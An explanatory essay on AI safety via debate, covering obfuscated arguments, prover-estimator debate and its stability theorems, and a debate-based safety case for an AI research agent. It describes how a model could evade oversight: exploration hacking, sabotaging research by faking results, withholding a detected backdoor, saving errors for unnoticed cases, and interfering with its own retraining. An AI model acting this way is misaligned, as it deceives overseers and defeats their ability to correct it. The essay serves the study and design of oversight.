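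Reading transcripts is a poor way to detect obfuscation, because a successful obfuscated argument looks honest. Developers can instead run debates on questions with known answers and measure how often the wrong answer wins. If that rate rose, they would know something was going wrong, though not necessarily that the cause was obfuscation. A low rate would be less informative, because questions people can already answer tend to have shorter arguments than the ones they need debate for. A model could lose whenever it lied on the test questions and still win by obfuscating on the harder ones.

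## The case that partial guarantees and prior knowledge still help

Even if an overseer can't stop debaters from learning to obfuscate, the overseer can refuse to believe a conclusion just because the argument for it went unrefuted. Accepting an answer only when its support meets a certain standard will rule out some true answers along with the false ones. But the overseer will know which questions are still open, and can try another method or leave them alone. An overseer fooled by a debater would act on the false answer without knowing that anything was wrong. On this view, obfuscated arguments make debate less useful but not unsafe.

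A protocol that rejected every answer would be safe in the same sense, so this position needs one that accepts a worthwhile share of true answers without letting obfuscated arguments win. The most developed attempt is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026. It relies, "for usefulness, not safety", on arguments being stable, meaning that slightly wrong probabilities for the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

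### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

In earlier forms of debate, the critic has to find the flaw in the argument. In this one, the prover, Alice, has to find a flaw in the probabilities given by the estimator, Bob. Alice states an answer and Bob says how likely it is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
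2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. If Bob's new estimates disagree with his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses points. If she said "about right", her score doesn't change.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and Alice gains or loses in proportion to the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

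Suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-line function has no bugs. Both debaters know that exactly one line is wrong, but neither knows which, so Bob gives her claim a 0% chance of being true. Alice splits the function into ten blocks of 100 lines and claims that each is correct. Bob gives each block a 90% chance of being correct. If he treated the blocks as independent, the chance that all ten are correct would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which contradicts his 0%. He avoids the contradiction by making his estimates conditional on one another, so that if the first nine blocks are correct, the tenth is certainly wrong. Alice then picks a block and splits it into ten, and Bob gives each smaller block 99%. After one more split, they reach single lines, and Bob gives each line 99.9%.

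The stakes grow each round. If they triple, the four rounds are worth 3, 9, 27 and 81 points. Suppose Alice says in the last round that 99.9% is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the line is correct and she gains 0.1% of 81, or about 0.08 points. In the remaining case she loses 99.9% of 81, or about 80.9 points. Bob has therefore held her average gain to zero without finding the bug, and she would do no better by saying "too high".

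Alice could win if she knew which line was wrong and Bob didn't. She would steer the debate to that line, call Bob's 99.9% too high and collect about 81 points, even though her original claim was false. The protocol therefore depends on Irving's condition that Bob knows what Alice knows.

### How an honest prover earns more

On the same scale, Alice can also earn one point at the start. A random draw turns Bob's opening probability into "true" or "false", and she gets the point if the result matches her answer. When both debaters are honest, she earns this point and nothing else.

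Bob might try to deny her the point by giving a true claim a low probability. How much he can distort the conclusion this way depends on ρ, a measure of stability. If his probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability that the subclaims imply for the claim they support is off by at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies leaves only half in favour, which is no longer a majority. A 25% error on each study can therefore make the conclusion completely wrong, so ρ is 4.

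Suppose ρ is 3 and Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 10%, an error of 0.9. If he then estimates the subclaims honestly, his two sets of estimates disagree and Alice gains 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 0.3 on some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. If he becomes honest in the next round, she gains 9 × 0.3, which is again 2.7 points. He can reduce the error to 0.1 and then to 1/30, but the stakes triple each round, so Alice still gains 81/30 = 2.7 points when the judge rules in the last round. Lying saves Bob 0.9 of the opening point, but he later loses 2.7 points because of it.

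In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving made rewards grow by a ratio r above 2, so that each reward outweighs all the earlier ones together. In the example, the last reward is worth 81 and the first three add up to 39, so Alice can recover from any earlier losses once Bob is fully exposed. But r also had to match the stability of her argument. If the argument can withstand errors of up to 10% in the subclaims, r has to be at least 10. The 2026 version makes the stakes grow by a factor of ρ. It also corrects an error in the main theorem, which Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed. The original definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, and the new one limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Bob now states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which includes all the conditional ones.

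Now suppose Alice's function has no bugs. Bob can lie by again giving 0% for the function, then 90%, 99% and 99.9%. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing on average until the last round, when the judge finds the line correct and she gains about 0.08 points. She would have gained a full point if Bob had been honest. Her argument fails because it is conjunctive, meaning that all ten blocks have to be correct. This makes ρ 10 at each split, and only tripling the stakes doesn't make up for Bob spreading his error across the blocks.

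Developers could make the stakes grow tenfold each round. The last round would then be worth 10,000 points, and Alice would gain 10 points for a line on which Bob was wrong by 0.001. But the reward for honesty would be tiny compared with the swings in the score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. Here that is about a thousand debates, one for each line.

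Alice may be able to defend the function another way, by supplying many tests so that Bob's doubts about any one of them matter little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest prover needs only one stable argument for each answer, and that training gives her a reason to look for it. The protocol may therefore accept some true answers it would have rejected at first, once the prover has learned to argue for them differently.

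### Why a good enough estimator exists

In the code example, it was easy to see what Bob should say. It is harder to show that, whatever Alice does, Bob has suitable probabilities and doesn't need far more computation than she uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by fixing Alice's strategy and constructing Bob's in steps.

They start with a Bob who considers every combination of true and false subclaims equally likely. Then they look for a small computation, using Alice's own abilities, that can tell his guesses from the correct answers by a margin of at least δ, averaged over all the questions. If they find one, they shift Bob's probabilities slightly to reduce its advantage and look again. This method of repeated small corrections is called online gradient descent, and it works even if an adversary chooses what to correct each time.

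A standard theorem limits the number of corrections. With q subclaims per round and a margin of δ, the proof allows at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, which is 7,200 for three subclaims and a margin of 10%. Once no corrections remain, Alice can't exploit Bob's errors by more than the margin, because any strategy for doing so would have been one of the computations they were looking for. Each correction adds a small piece to Bob that calls on Alice's abilities, so the limit on corrections also limits his size.

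Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the correct answers, which the debate is meant to find. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. The bound on his size also grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten, so the result is useful only if Alice breaks claims into a few subclaims at a time.

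Against this Bob, an Alice who is always wrong averages about zero, and one who is right on 80% of questions averages at most 0.8 points plus a small margin. Developers could therefore use Alice's average score to set a lower bound on her accuracy. If she averages 0.75 against a Bob this good, she must be right at least about 75% of the time. But keeping the margin small may require a very large Bob. For a margin of 0.05 points in the four-round example, the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of about 2.6 million, though this is an upper limit and a real estimator might need much less.

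Another guarantee covers where training should end up if Bob adapts fully to each version of Alice. With a tolerance of 1%, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. In the four-round example, though, this requires her to have stable arguments on all but about one question in 8,100, and to know the answers to her own subclaims on all but about one in 8,100. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a mixture of questions in which a quarter have no stable argument. For such a mixture, developers would have to rely on the link between Alice's score and her accuracy.

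### What the result changes

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but she wrote in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. She thought the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading and believed the next version would change it. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

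Pfau asked her why the result hadn't substantially changed her view, and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, the ability of honest debaters to win for true answers. In that case, he thought, the result should still change the minds of most other people who knew about the problem. Or she might think that a proof that a small Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice.

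Barnes replied that for her the problem had always been completeness, and that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. She and Christiano had posed the problem in 2020 as one of telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which prover-estimator debate still can't do. It would give almost no reward to either the debater who denies that RSA-2048 has prime factors or an honest debater with a long proof in which every step has to hold. The honest physics arguments from 2020 would do badly for the same reason.

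Irving agreed with Barnes's initial comment, and he and Brown-Cohen write in their post that the paper doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. So the two sides don't disagree about the mathematics. People who feared that debate would reward lies whenever nobody could find the flaw have good reason to be less worried, but there is no new reason to hope that debate can recognise true but fragile arguments.

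The result improves on refusing all long arguments, which would also exclude the stable ones. Under the protocol, an honest prover can win with a stable argument far too large for anyone to write out. Pfau's other suggestion remains a serious worry, because the proof doesn't show developers how to obtain the estimator it describes. Researchers have since begun to train models in games based on the protocol.

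### What an overseer loses

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it does less as conditions get worse but doesn't fail dangerously. Debate would degrade gracefully if harder questions led to more refusals to answer but not more false answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 research questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. Of the correct answers, 45 have stable arguments and 25 have only fragile ones. Of the incorrect answers, 18 can be refuted by a stable argument for the opposite answer, while the other 12 rest on obfuscated arguments.

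An overseer who accepts every argument that nobody can refute accepts 82 of 100 answers, and about one in seven of those is wrong. With an ideal version of prover-estimator debate, the overseer accepts 45 answers, rejects 18 and leaves 37 undecided. None of the accepted answers is wrong, but the undecided group includes 25 right answers that the overseer can't tell apart from the 12 wrong ones. Harder questions leave more answers undecided.

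The theorem concerns Alice's average reward over many questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they haven't shown that the judge can always tell which debater is right on a particular question. An overseer could repeat each debate and accept an answer only if the prover keeps earning about as much as an honest prover should. Some wrong answers might still get through, because Bob's estimates only have to be good on average.

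Whether the more cautious overseer does better depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one unit, acting on a wrong one loses c units, and leaving a question undecided does neither. The overseer who accepts every unrefuted argument gets 70 − 12c and the cautious one gets 45, so caution is better if c is more than about 2.1. If the undecided group instead contained 36 right answers and one wrong one, caution would be better only if c were more than 36.

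### When refusing to decide is costly

Leaving a question undecided is harmless only if doing nothing is safe. Developers who get no answer about whether to release a new and possibly dangerous model can wait, but waiting to install a patch for a security hole that attackers are already using leaves the hole open. Developers also have to decide in advance how to treat a missing answer. If they require proof that a plan is safe, they will stop the plan when the question is undecided, but if they require proof that it is dangerous, they will go ahead with it.

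If Barnes and Christiano were right that many important decisions lack checkable arguments, the undecided group will contain many of the important questions people wanted help with.

Refusing to answer can also put a system at a competitive disadvantage. In the comments on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, worried that debates would raise questions human judges had never considered and might judge badly. Irving replied that the protocol wouldn't be competitive if debaters couldn't avoid this problem by using questions that people judge well. Dai then asked how competitive Irving's team was aiming to be.

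A later reply to Dai used an analogy from physics, in which people might know only an older theory, like Newton's, while AI systems had discovered a better one that no oversight method could confirm. People could still know the conditions in which they had tested the older theory, and refuse to answer questions outside them. The reply called this a "capability cap", because the systems would have knowledge that people couldn't use. A cap is tolerable if people can get by without the better theory, but not if several AI systems are competing and only those that use it can win. Dai objected that people can see an imperfect theory fail on some questions but can't state exactly where it is reliable, so they may not know when to refuse.

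Refusing to accept unsupported claims also doesn't help against a model that doesn't report a danger. A prover that has detected a backdoor in code can leave it unmentioned. Training should discourage this, because the prover misses out on points it could have earned by reporting the backdoor, but only if it argues honestly often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

### A safety case built on debate

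In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make a system safe to use. They did most of the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

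The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question. It works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people a week or two, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system answers their questions but can't run any code.

The argument's four main claims are that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing it well means giving correct answers except in a small fraction of cases, that this fraction stays small while the agent is in use, and that the agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

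To support the third claim, developers keep debating the agent's answers and actions after training and keep retraining it on the results. A model that behaved well only during training would gain little, because the same incentives would still apply. They check the final paper more thoroughly by running several debates about it and using it only if it passes them all. This again gives up some true answers for safety, since a sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has only a 60% chance of passing ten, if the debates are independent.

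Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate would serve as the protocol. They say the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, so it remains safe but becomes less useful. But they identified several ways for a false answer to win even if the protocol handles obfuscation.

One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that training would reward, so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose the model playing Bob knows that Alice's function contains a bug but still gives her claim 100%. Alice then gets the opening point for a lie. The soundness theorem shows that a better strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Developers therefore need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues, who use this term, suggested freezing Alice and training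 Bob further against her, for example. If her score barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. They said nobody yet knew how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

A commenter on the forum version thought that this assumption contained most of the original problem. A model might know a password that people could verify but would never guess, and a full guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals it. The commenter saw little difference between ensuring this and making a model try to tell people everything they can check, which is close to solving alignment and requires much of what research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to achieve. But the commenter thought developers could handle some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of capability, which would be enough for a partial guarantee but not a general one.

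The sketch also assumes good human input. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, and debaters can learn to exploit them. If a model stands in for the judges, it must represent their judgement faithfully. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so Alice might define a term differently in different subclaims, as a debater did with "the iceberg" in the physics experiments. A judge who sees only the last subclaim could miss this, and a stable argument can contain such a trick as easily as a fragile one.

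### How many errors a deployment can tolerate

Even if all these assumptions hold, debate only keeps the error rate low. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. It will take ten bad actions on average, which is acceptable if sabotage needs 50 but not if it needs five. If a single bad action can cause a disaster, a 1% rate is too high, because the chance of at least one bad action in the run is over 99.99%.

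Buhl and colleagues assumed that each error does as much damage as a highly competent and hostile system could cause. They therefore limited the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage before the next retraining. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from adding up between runs. In a high-stakes setting, retraining may come too late, so developers would need separate evidence that the agent will not change its behaviour after training.

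One author conceded in the forum discussion that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might interfere with its own retraining, for instance, or people might be persuaded to relax the restrictions. The paper says current techniques don't allow a strong argument of this kind.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety cases in other industries, raise a broader objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise safety cases from the alignment field for concentrating on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than a case based on test results, because its central evidence is a theory of what training rewards. But it starts from a pretrained model and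 doesn't cover how earlier decisions could have made that model less likely to deceive.

### What experience with models adds

People also have evidence about models from using them. If Pfau is right to expect usable answers from models even where people can't check them, debate doesn't have to establish every answer on its own, and an overseer can use what people know about the model to decide what to do with the answers that debate leaves undecided.

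Suppose a model is right on 95 questions out of 100, and debate leaves 50 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones undecided. An undecided answer then has about a 93% chance of being right. That may be enough for choosing which experiment to run next, one of Pfau's examples, where a bad choice wastes some time, but it isn't enough for deciding whether a powerful system is safe to release.

Usable answers don't guarantee adequate oversight, and Pfau didn't claim they did. In April 2025, two months before that exchange, he gave a talk called *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, in which he described existing methods as inadequate for supervising tasks that people can't judge well, "even ignoring deceptive alignment". Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue other goals later.

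The argument from experience is weakest for deceptive models. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive, and then watch it answer 100 checkable questions correctly. A careless model that gets one question in ten wrong would manage this only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the record is strong evidence against carelessness. But a deceptive model that knew people could check the answers would get all 100 right, just as an honest one would, so the record gives people no reason to lower their 5% estimate.

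Buhl and colleagues themselves relied on expectations about models at one point. They thought that if a theorem showed a system's error rate was low, people should in practice give significant weight to the possibility that it was fully aligned, or at least not badly misaligned. They considered it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the remaining errors would be minor. But a deceptive model could save its errors for cases where they did the most damage and the judges were least likely to notice. The main argument of the sketch therefore treats every error as the worst possible one.

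Experience with a model can be evidence against deception if it includes situations where a deceptive model would act differently from an honest one. Buhl and colleagues suggested combining debate with evidence from the model's internals and from honeypots, which are staged situations where a model seems able to misbehave unobserved. Good behavior in honeypots would lower the 5%, as long as the model couldn't tell that they were staged.

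## Whether models' knowledge has compact and stable arguments

Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest prover only if she can find a stable argument, so its value depends on how much of a capable model's knowledge has stable arguments. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes suggested that, apart from exceptions like unsupervised translation, there may usually be an honest argument that is compact and stable enough to win. Barnes counted this among the main reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments will rarely matter in practice.

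### How stability is defined

Each step of an argument uses the probabilities of several subclaims to estimate the probability of the claim they support. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues called a step (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the claim by less than ρε. They required ρ to be below 1, and set it to ½ in their main theorem, so errors had to shrink at each step up the argument tree.

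Suppose a claim rests on five independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to be correct, and holds if most of them are correct. The chance that it fails is less than 1%. If the claim instead rests on a chain of five steps that all have to hold, and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that it fails is about 41%. With ε at 10% and ρ at ½, the limit is 5%, so only the majority argument is stable.

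Barnes read the definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunctive argument or "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct". That is a correct reading of the 2025 definition, which therefore excludes a large share of ordinary careful reasoning.

The corrected 2026 definition is more lenient in one way and stricter in another. It is more lenient because it allows ρ to be larger than 1, so errors may grow from level to level, though the debate then takes more resources. It is stricter because it also covers errors that occur together. In the five-piece example, Bob could say there is a one in six chance that three of the pieces are wrong, and that any three are equally likely. Each piece is then wrong with probability 10%, as before, but the majority is wrong almost 17% of the time. Under this lie, a third piece is certain to be wrong once two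 are. The 2025 limit on conditional probabilities didn't cover that case, but the 2026 limit on overall probabilities does.

Li and colleagues identify the corrected condition with fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity from complexity theory. Each subclaim gets a weight, and ρ is the smallest total weight for which every set of errors that would overturn the claim weighs at least 1. In the five-step chain, any single error overturns the claim, so every step needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 5. In the majority, overturning the claim takes three errors, so a weight of ⅓ each is enough and ρ is 5/3. Over four levels, ρᵈ is about 8 for majorities and 625 for chains, which equals the number of leaves. Barnes's objection therefore still applies to long conjunctive arguments, but as an objection about the resources debate needs.

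### Being slightly wrong everywhere

Suppose errors of at most ε in the subclaims can overturn a true claim. A dishonest Bob can then deny the claim while being wrong by at most ε on each subclaim, as he was with the bug-free function. The consistency check doesn't help Alice, and she can only move on to a subclaim where Bob is wrong by ε.

By then, she may have lost a full stake in an earlier round. She can make up for it only if ε times the next stake is at least as large as the stake she lost, so the stakes must grow by a factor r of at least 1/ε. The developers' choice of r therefore determines how fragile an honest argument can be.

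The 2025 proof left a wider margin and made the stakes grow by a factor of 8/ε, or 80 if ε is 10%. In a debate with three levels of decomposition, Alice's reward for a correct opening answer is about one 41-millionth of the final stake.

Li and colleagues deal with fragile arguments more directly. Alice states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob calculates ρ from her answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues there. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim she also got wrong. He needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which of her answers are wrong.

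In their example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a modelling assumption is justified. The judge will accept this if a majority of 99 published papers are both correct and in favour of it. How hard it is to catch a false claim depends on how many papers Alice says support her. The last column below is for a three-level debate in which every claim is split in the same way.

| Papers said to be in favour | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a false claim |
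|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 270 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 3,500 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 580,000 |

Every row uses the same rule for combining the papers, so an argument's stability depends on how lopsided the evidence is as well as on its form. Even an honest prover with a correct answer will struggle to find a stable argument for it if the evidence is nearly balanced.

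Computations still need to tolerate errors when there is no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover, and one of its results applies to computations whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues calculate that ρ is then at most about 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates errors in 10% of the answers has a ρ of at most about 10.

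Defenders of the restriction argue that people should distrust fragile arguments anyway if the steps depend on imprecise human judgement. This justifies the judge's caution, but it doesn't show that models' knowledge can be expressed in less fragile arguments. A model that is far more reliable than the judge on each step may be justified in believing a conclusion even when the judge should doubt it.

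### Compact arguments and answerable subclaims

In the same discussion, Irving said that an argument must also be compact and that the prover must know the correct answers to her own subclaims, which he and his co-authors call A-provability.

Barnes pointed out that compactness can make up for a lack of stability, and vice versa. She said the key factor is how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is dishonest as the debate explores the tree. An argument with three levels and a ρ of 10 is about as demanding to debate as one with ten levels and a ρ of 2, because 10³ is 1,000 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A less stable argument can therefore be practical to debate if it is shallow, while a deep one has to be very stable. The number of subclaims at each level matters less, although increasing it makes the estimator in the 2025 protocol much larger.

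A-provability rules out arguments whose redundancy is artificial. Suppose a problem assigns a yes-or-no answer to each of the 2⁴⁰ possible settings of 40 switches. Mathematicians can construct a polynomial, called a multilinear extension, that matches all these answers and also has values at settings other than "on" and "off", using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Anyone who knows 41 of the polynomial's values along a line through one of the original settings can calculate the answer there. Each setting has a huge number of such lines through it, so its answer seems to have plenty of separate evidence, although calculating one of the new values may require adding up about a trillion of the original answers.

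Irving called such constructions "silly things" that would otherwise always supply enough independent evidence for stability. The prover could describe this evidence but couldn't produce it. The constructions also require a mathematical description of the original problem, and human judgement has none. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt such methods to people, because doing so would be like having to read the code that implements human judgement.

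### Building stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that stable arguments exist whenever each human judgement in a proof has enough independent evidence behind it. Their construction follows John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and taking a majority vote.

In the five-step chain, suppose the prover supports each step with five independent pieces of evidence, each 90% reliable, and accepts the step if most of them favour it. Each step is then about 99.1% reliable, and the whole chain holds about 96% of the time instead of 59%. With nine pieces per step, it holds about 99.6% of the time. Weaker evidence also works, but the prover needs more of it. If each piece is right only two thirds of the time, the prover needs nearly 50 pieces to make a step 99% reliable.

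For a deeper tree, the prover has to repeat the vote at every level to keep errors from building up across levels. Each copy of a branch needs evidence that no other copy uses. With five-way votes at each of four levels, every judgement in the original argument needs 5⁴, or 625, independent pieces of evidence. Few claims in ordinary subjects have that much, so the construction shows that stability is possible in principle but gives little indication of how often a prover could achieve it.

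Even a small amount of evidence is hard to use if nobody knows whether its errors are independent. Suppose five pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If there is instead a 5% chance that a shared fault makes all five wrong, and separate errors account for the rest of each piece's error rate, the majority is right only about 95% of the time. Adding more evidence with the same fault would not raise that above 95%. A judge who checked the pieces one at a time would find a 10% error rate whether or not they shared a fault.

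Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that people can't verify independence by judging each piece of evidence on its own. They need to know something about how the evidence came about. Mistakes about independence also affect safety. If an argument is merely unstable, prover-estimator debate denies the prover her reward and accepts nothing false. But if the judge accepts a majority vote in place of the original argument and the evidence isn't independent, the vote may give the wrong answer, and an honest prover would be rewarded for answering a question other than the original one.

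The debaters could also argue about independence, but the argument that five studies are independent may itself be fragile, because one undisclosed dataset shared by all five would overturn it. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge given three pieces of evidence can accurately say if they are independent. They also ask whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions.

### Which questions are likely to have stable arguments

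Both of the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published from the physics debates were long and fragile, which is discouraging, though the sample is small. But Barnes suggested in 2025 that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

For the ice cube with an air bubble in it, an honest debater could argue that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, which is the amount it melts into, so the water level stays the same. Another argument uses the pressure at the bottom of a straight-sided glass, which depends on the water's depth and has to support the total weight. Melting doesn't change that weight, so the depth stays the same. Someone could also melt some ice and check the water level. If one of these arguments contains a mistake, the others can still support the conclusion,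 though the two calculations share a theory of fluids and both neglect the weight of the trapped air.

**Mathematical proofs** are usually conjunctive, and a long one is a poor candidate unless the debaters can write it out for a proof checker. Some mathematical claims do have stable evidence. To show that RSA-2048 is composite, Alice can run a fast primality test with 20 different starting numbers. One positive result is enough, so all 20 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, and ρ is 1. The dishonest claim that none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor has a ρ of 1,000. But all 20 test results depend on the theorem that a positive result implies a composite number, and that theorem's proof can be fragile because it is also a chain of steps.

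In **code review**, some claims are much easier to support than others. The claim that a program contains no bugs is conjunctive, since one bad line refutes it. The claim that it fails on fewer than 1% of normal inputs is much easier to support, because a program that failed on 1% or more would pass all 300 tests on randomly chosen inputs less than 5% of the time. The judge knows these tests are independent because the inputs are chosen at random. But the tests provide almost no evidence against a backdoor that opens for one secret password, because they are very unlikely to try it.

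**Forecasts** can be stable or fragile. A prediction that a bill will pass in a chamber of 99 members can rest on 99 claims, one about each member's vote. The prediction is stable if 66 members are expected to vote for the bill and very fragile if 50 are. When the vote is close, the prover can make a more modest claim. With 50 expected votes in favour, ρ is 50 for the claim that the bill will pass, but only 16.5 for the claim that it will get between 45 and 55 votes. The modest claim may be less useful to someone who needs to know whether the bill will pass. Forecasts of a sequence of events are fragile for the same reason as long proofs. For example, a treaty that governments have to negotiate, sign, ratify and obey can fail at any stage.

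**Research conclusions** often mix both structures. A social science result may require sound data, a justified model, correct code and no cherry-picking, such as calculating hundreds of statistics for different groups and reporting the most surprising one. A failure in any of these can ruin the result. But if each requirement has its own 99 pieces of evidence and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only about 4 × 4 = 16 for the whole tree of 396 leaves. A short chain of well-supported claims therefore keeps ρ small, which is encouraging because much scientific reasoning seems to have this form.

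Scientists typically test how fragile a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is by dropping each study in turn and seeing how far the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this practice as a reason to regard stability as a natural requirement. But this test is weaker than the one debate needs. If 52 of 99 papers favour a claim, dropping any one paper leaves a majority in favour, but errors in three of the 52 would overturn that majority.

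### The proof-advice test

Judgements about what to do next in research are harder to classify, because people often can't say what their evidence is. Pfau considered it a priority to find out how often such questions have stable arguments, and proposed a test in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Debaters who can see a textbook proof that the judge can't see debate whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Researchers can look up the answer, so they can measure how often the judge gets it right.

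The dispute is about which proof the book contains, and a dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct. For example, there are many proofs of the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial has a root among the complex numbers. If the book uses Liouville's theorem, a result about functions of complex numbers, the dishonest debater can present a valid topological proof and claim that it is the one in the book. Checking the proof's steps won't help the judge. The honest debater has to argue about which proof would be natural in that book, which takes the kind of taste that researchers use when they give advice.

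Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this domain. An honest debater might point out that the book is about complex analysis, that it proves Liouville's theorem just before, and that the author generally prefers short proofs. Each point makes the answer more likely, and none is essential. But most books on complex analysis prove Liouville's theorem, so the first two points are closely related, and the judge could easily count much of the same evidence twice.

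A high success rate would suggest that debaters can turn taste into arguments a judge can use. It wouldn't by itself show that the arguments were stable, because a judge who knew the usual proof of a famous theorem might do well without listening to the debaters. Researchers could compare the results with the judge's unaided answers, and remove or reverse individual pieces of evidence to see how often the verdict changed. Failure would also be ambiguous, because there might be no stable argument for the answer, or the debaters might not have found it, as Barnes suspects happened in the physics experiments.

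## Whether a judge can tell when a flaw would have been found

An argument that is too fragile for prover-estimator debate may still deserve trust. If the critic knows the subject well enough to go straight to any mistake, and finds none, the judge has good reason to accept the argument however many steps it has. But the judge needs to know how good the critic's search was, because a critic will also find nothing when a flaw is too well hidden.

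### How much a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an argument is flawed, and that the critic would find a flaw with probability d if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

If an argument has a 20% chance of being flawed and a search finds no flaw, how far that chance falls depends on how many flaws such a search usually finds. If it usually finds half of them, the chance falls to about 11%. If it finds 95%, the chance falls to 1.2%, but if it finds only 1%, the chance is still 19.8%. To get below 1%, the judge needs a search that finds at least 96% of flaws.

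A judge who doesn't know d has to average over its possible values. If the judge thinks d is equally likely to be 95% or 1%, a failed search lowers the judge's estimate of the chance of a flaw only to 11.5%, even when d is in fact 95%.

The critic's past success may be a poor guide to d, the chance that it finds a flaw if there is one. A critic might find 95% of ordinary mistakes but only 1% of the flaws in obfuscated arguments. Training penalises false arguments that critics can refute, so a growing share of the remaining false arguments may be obfuscated. If nine in ten are, d is about 10%, and a failed search lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 18%. Repeating the search helps only if later searches can find what the first one missed. If ten searches each find half of all flaws, the chance falls to about one in 4,000 when the searches are independent, but only to 11% when they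 are run by copies of a model that all miss the same flaws.

Sometimes the judge can calculate d from the form of the argument. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim holds if a majority of 99 papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those 66 papers don't support it. If the judge picks ten of them at random, assesses each correctly and finds that all ten support the claim, a 20% chance that Alice is wrong falls to about 1.4%. If she had said that exactly 50 papers support the claim, the same check would lower it only to about 17%. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved rules out doing much better through procedure alone, so a high d for such fragile arguments has to come from what the debaters understand about the subject.

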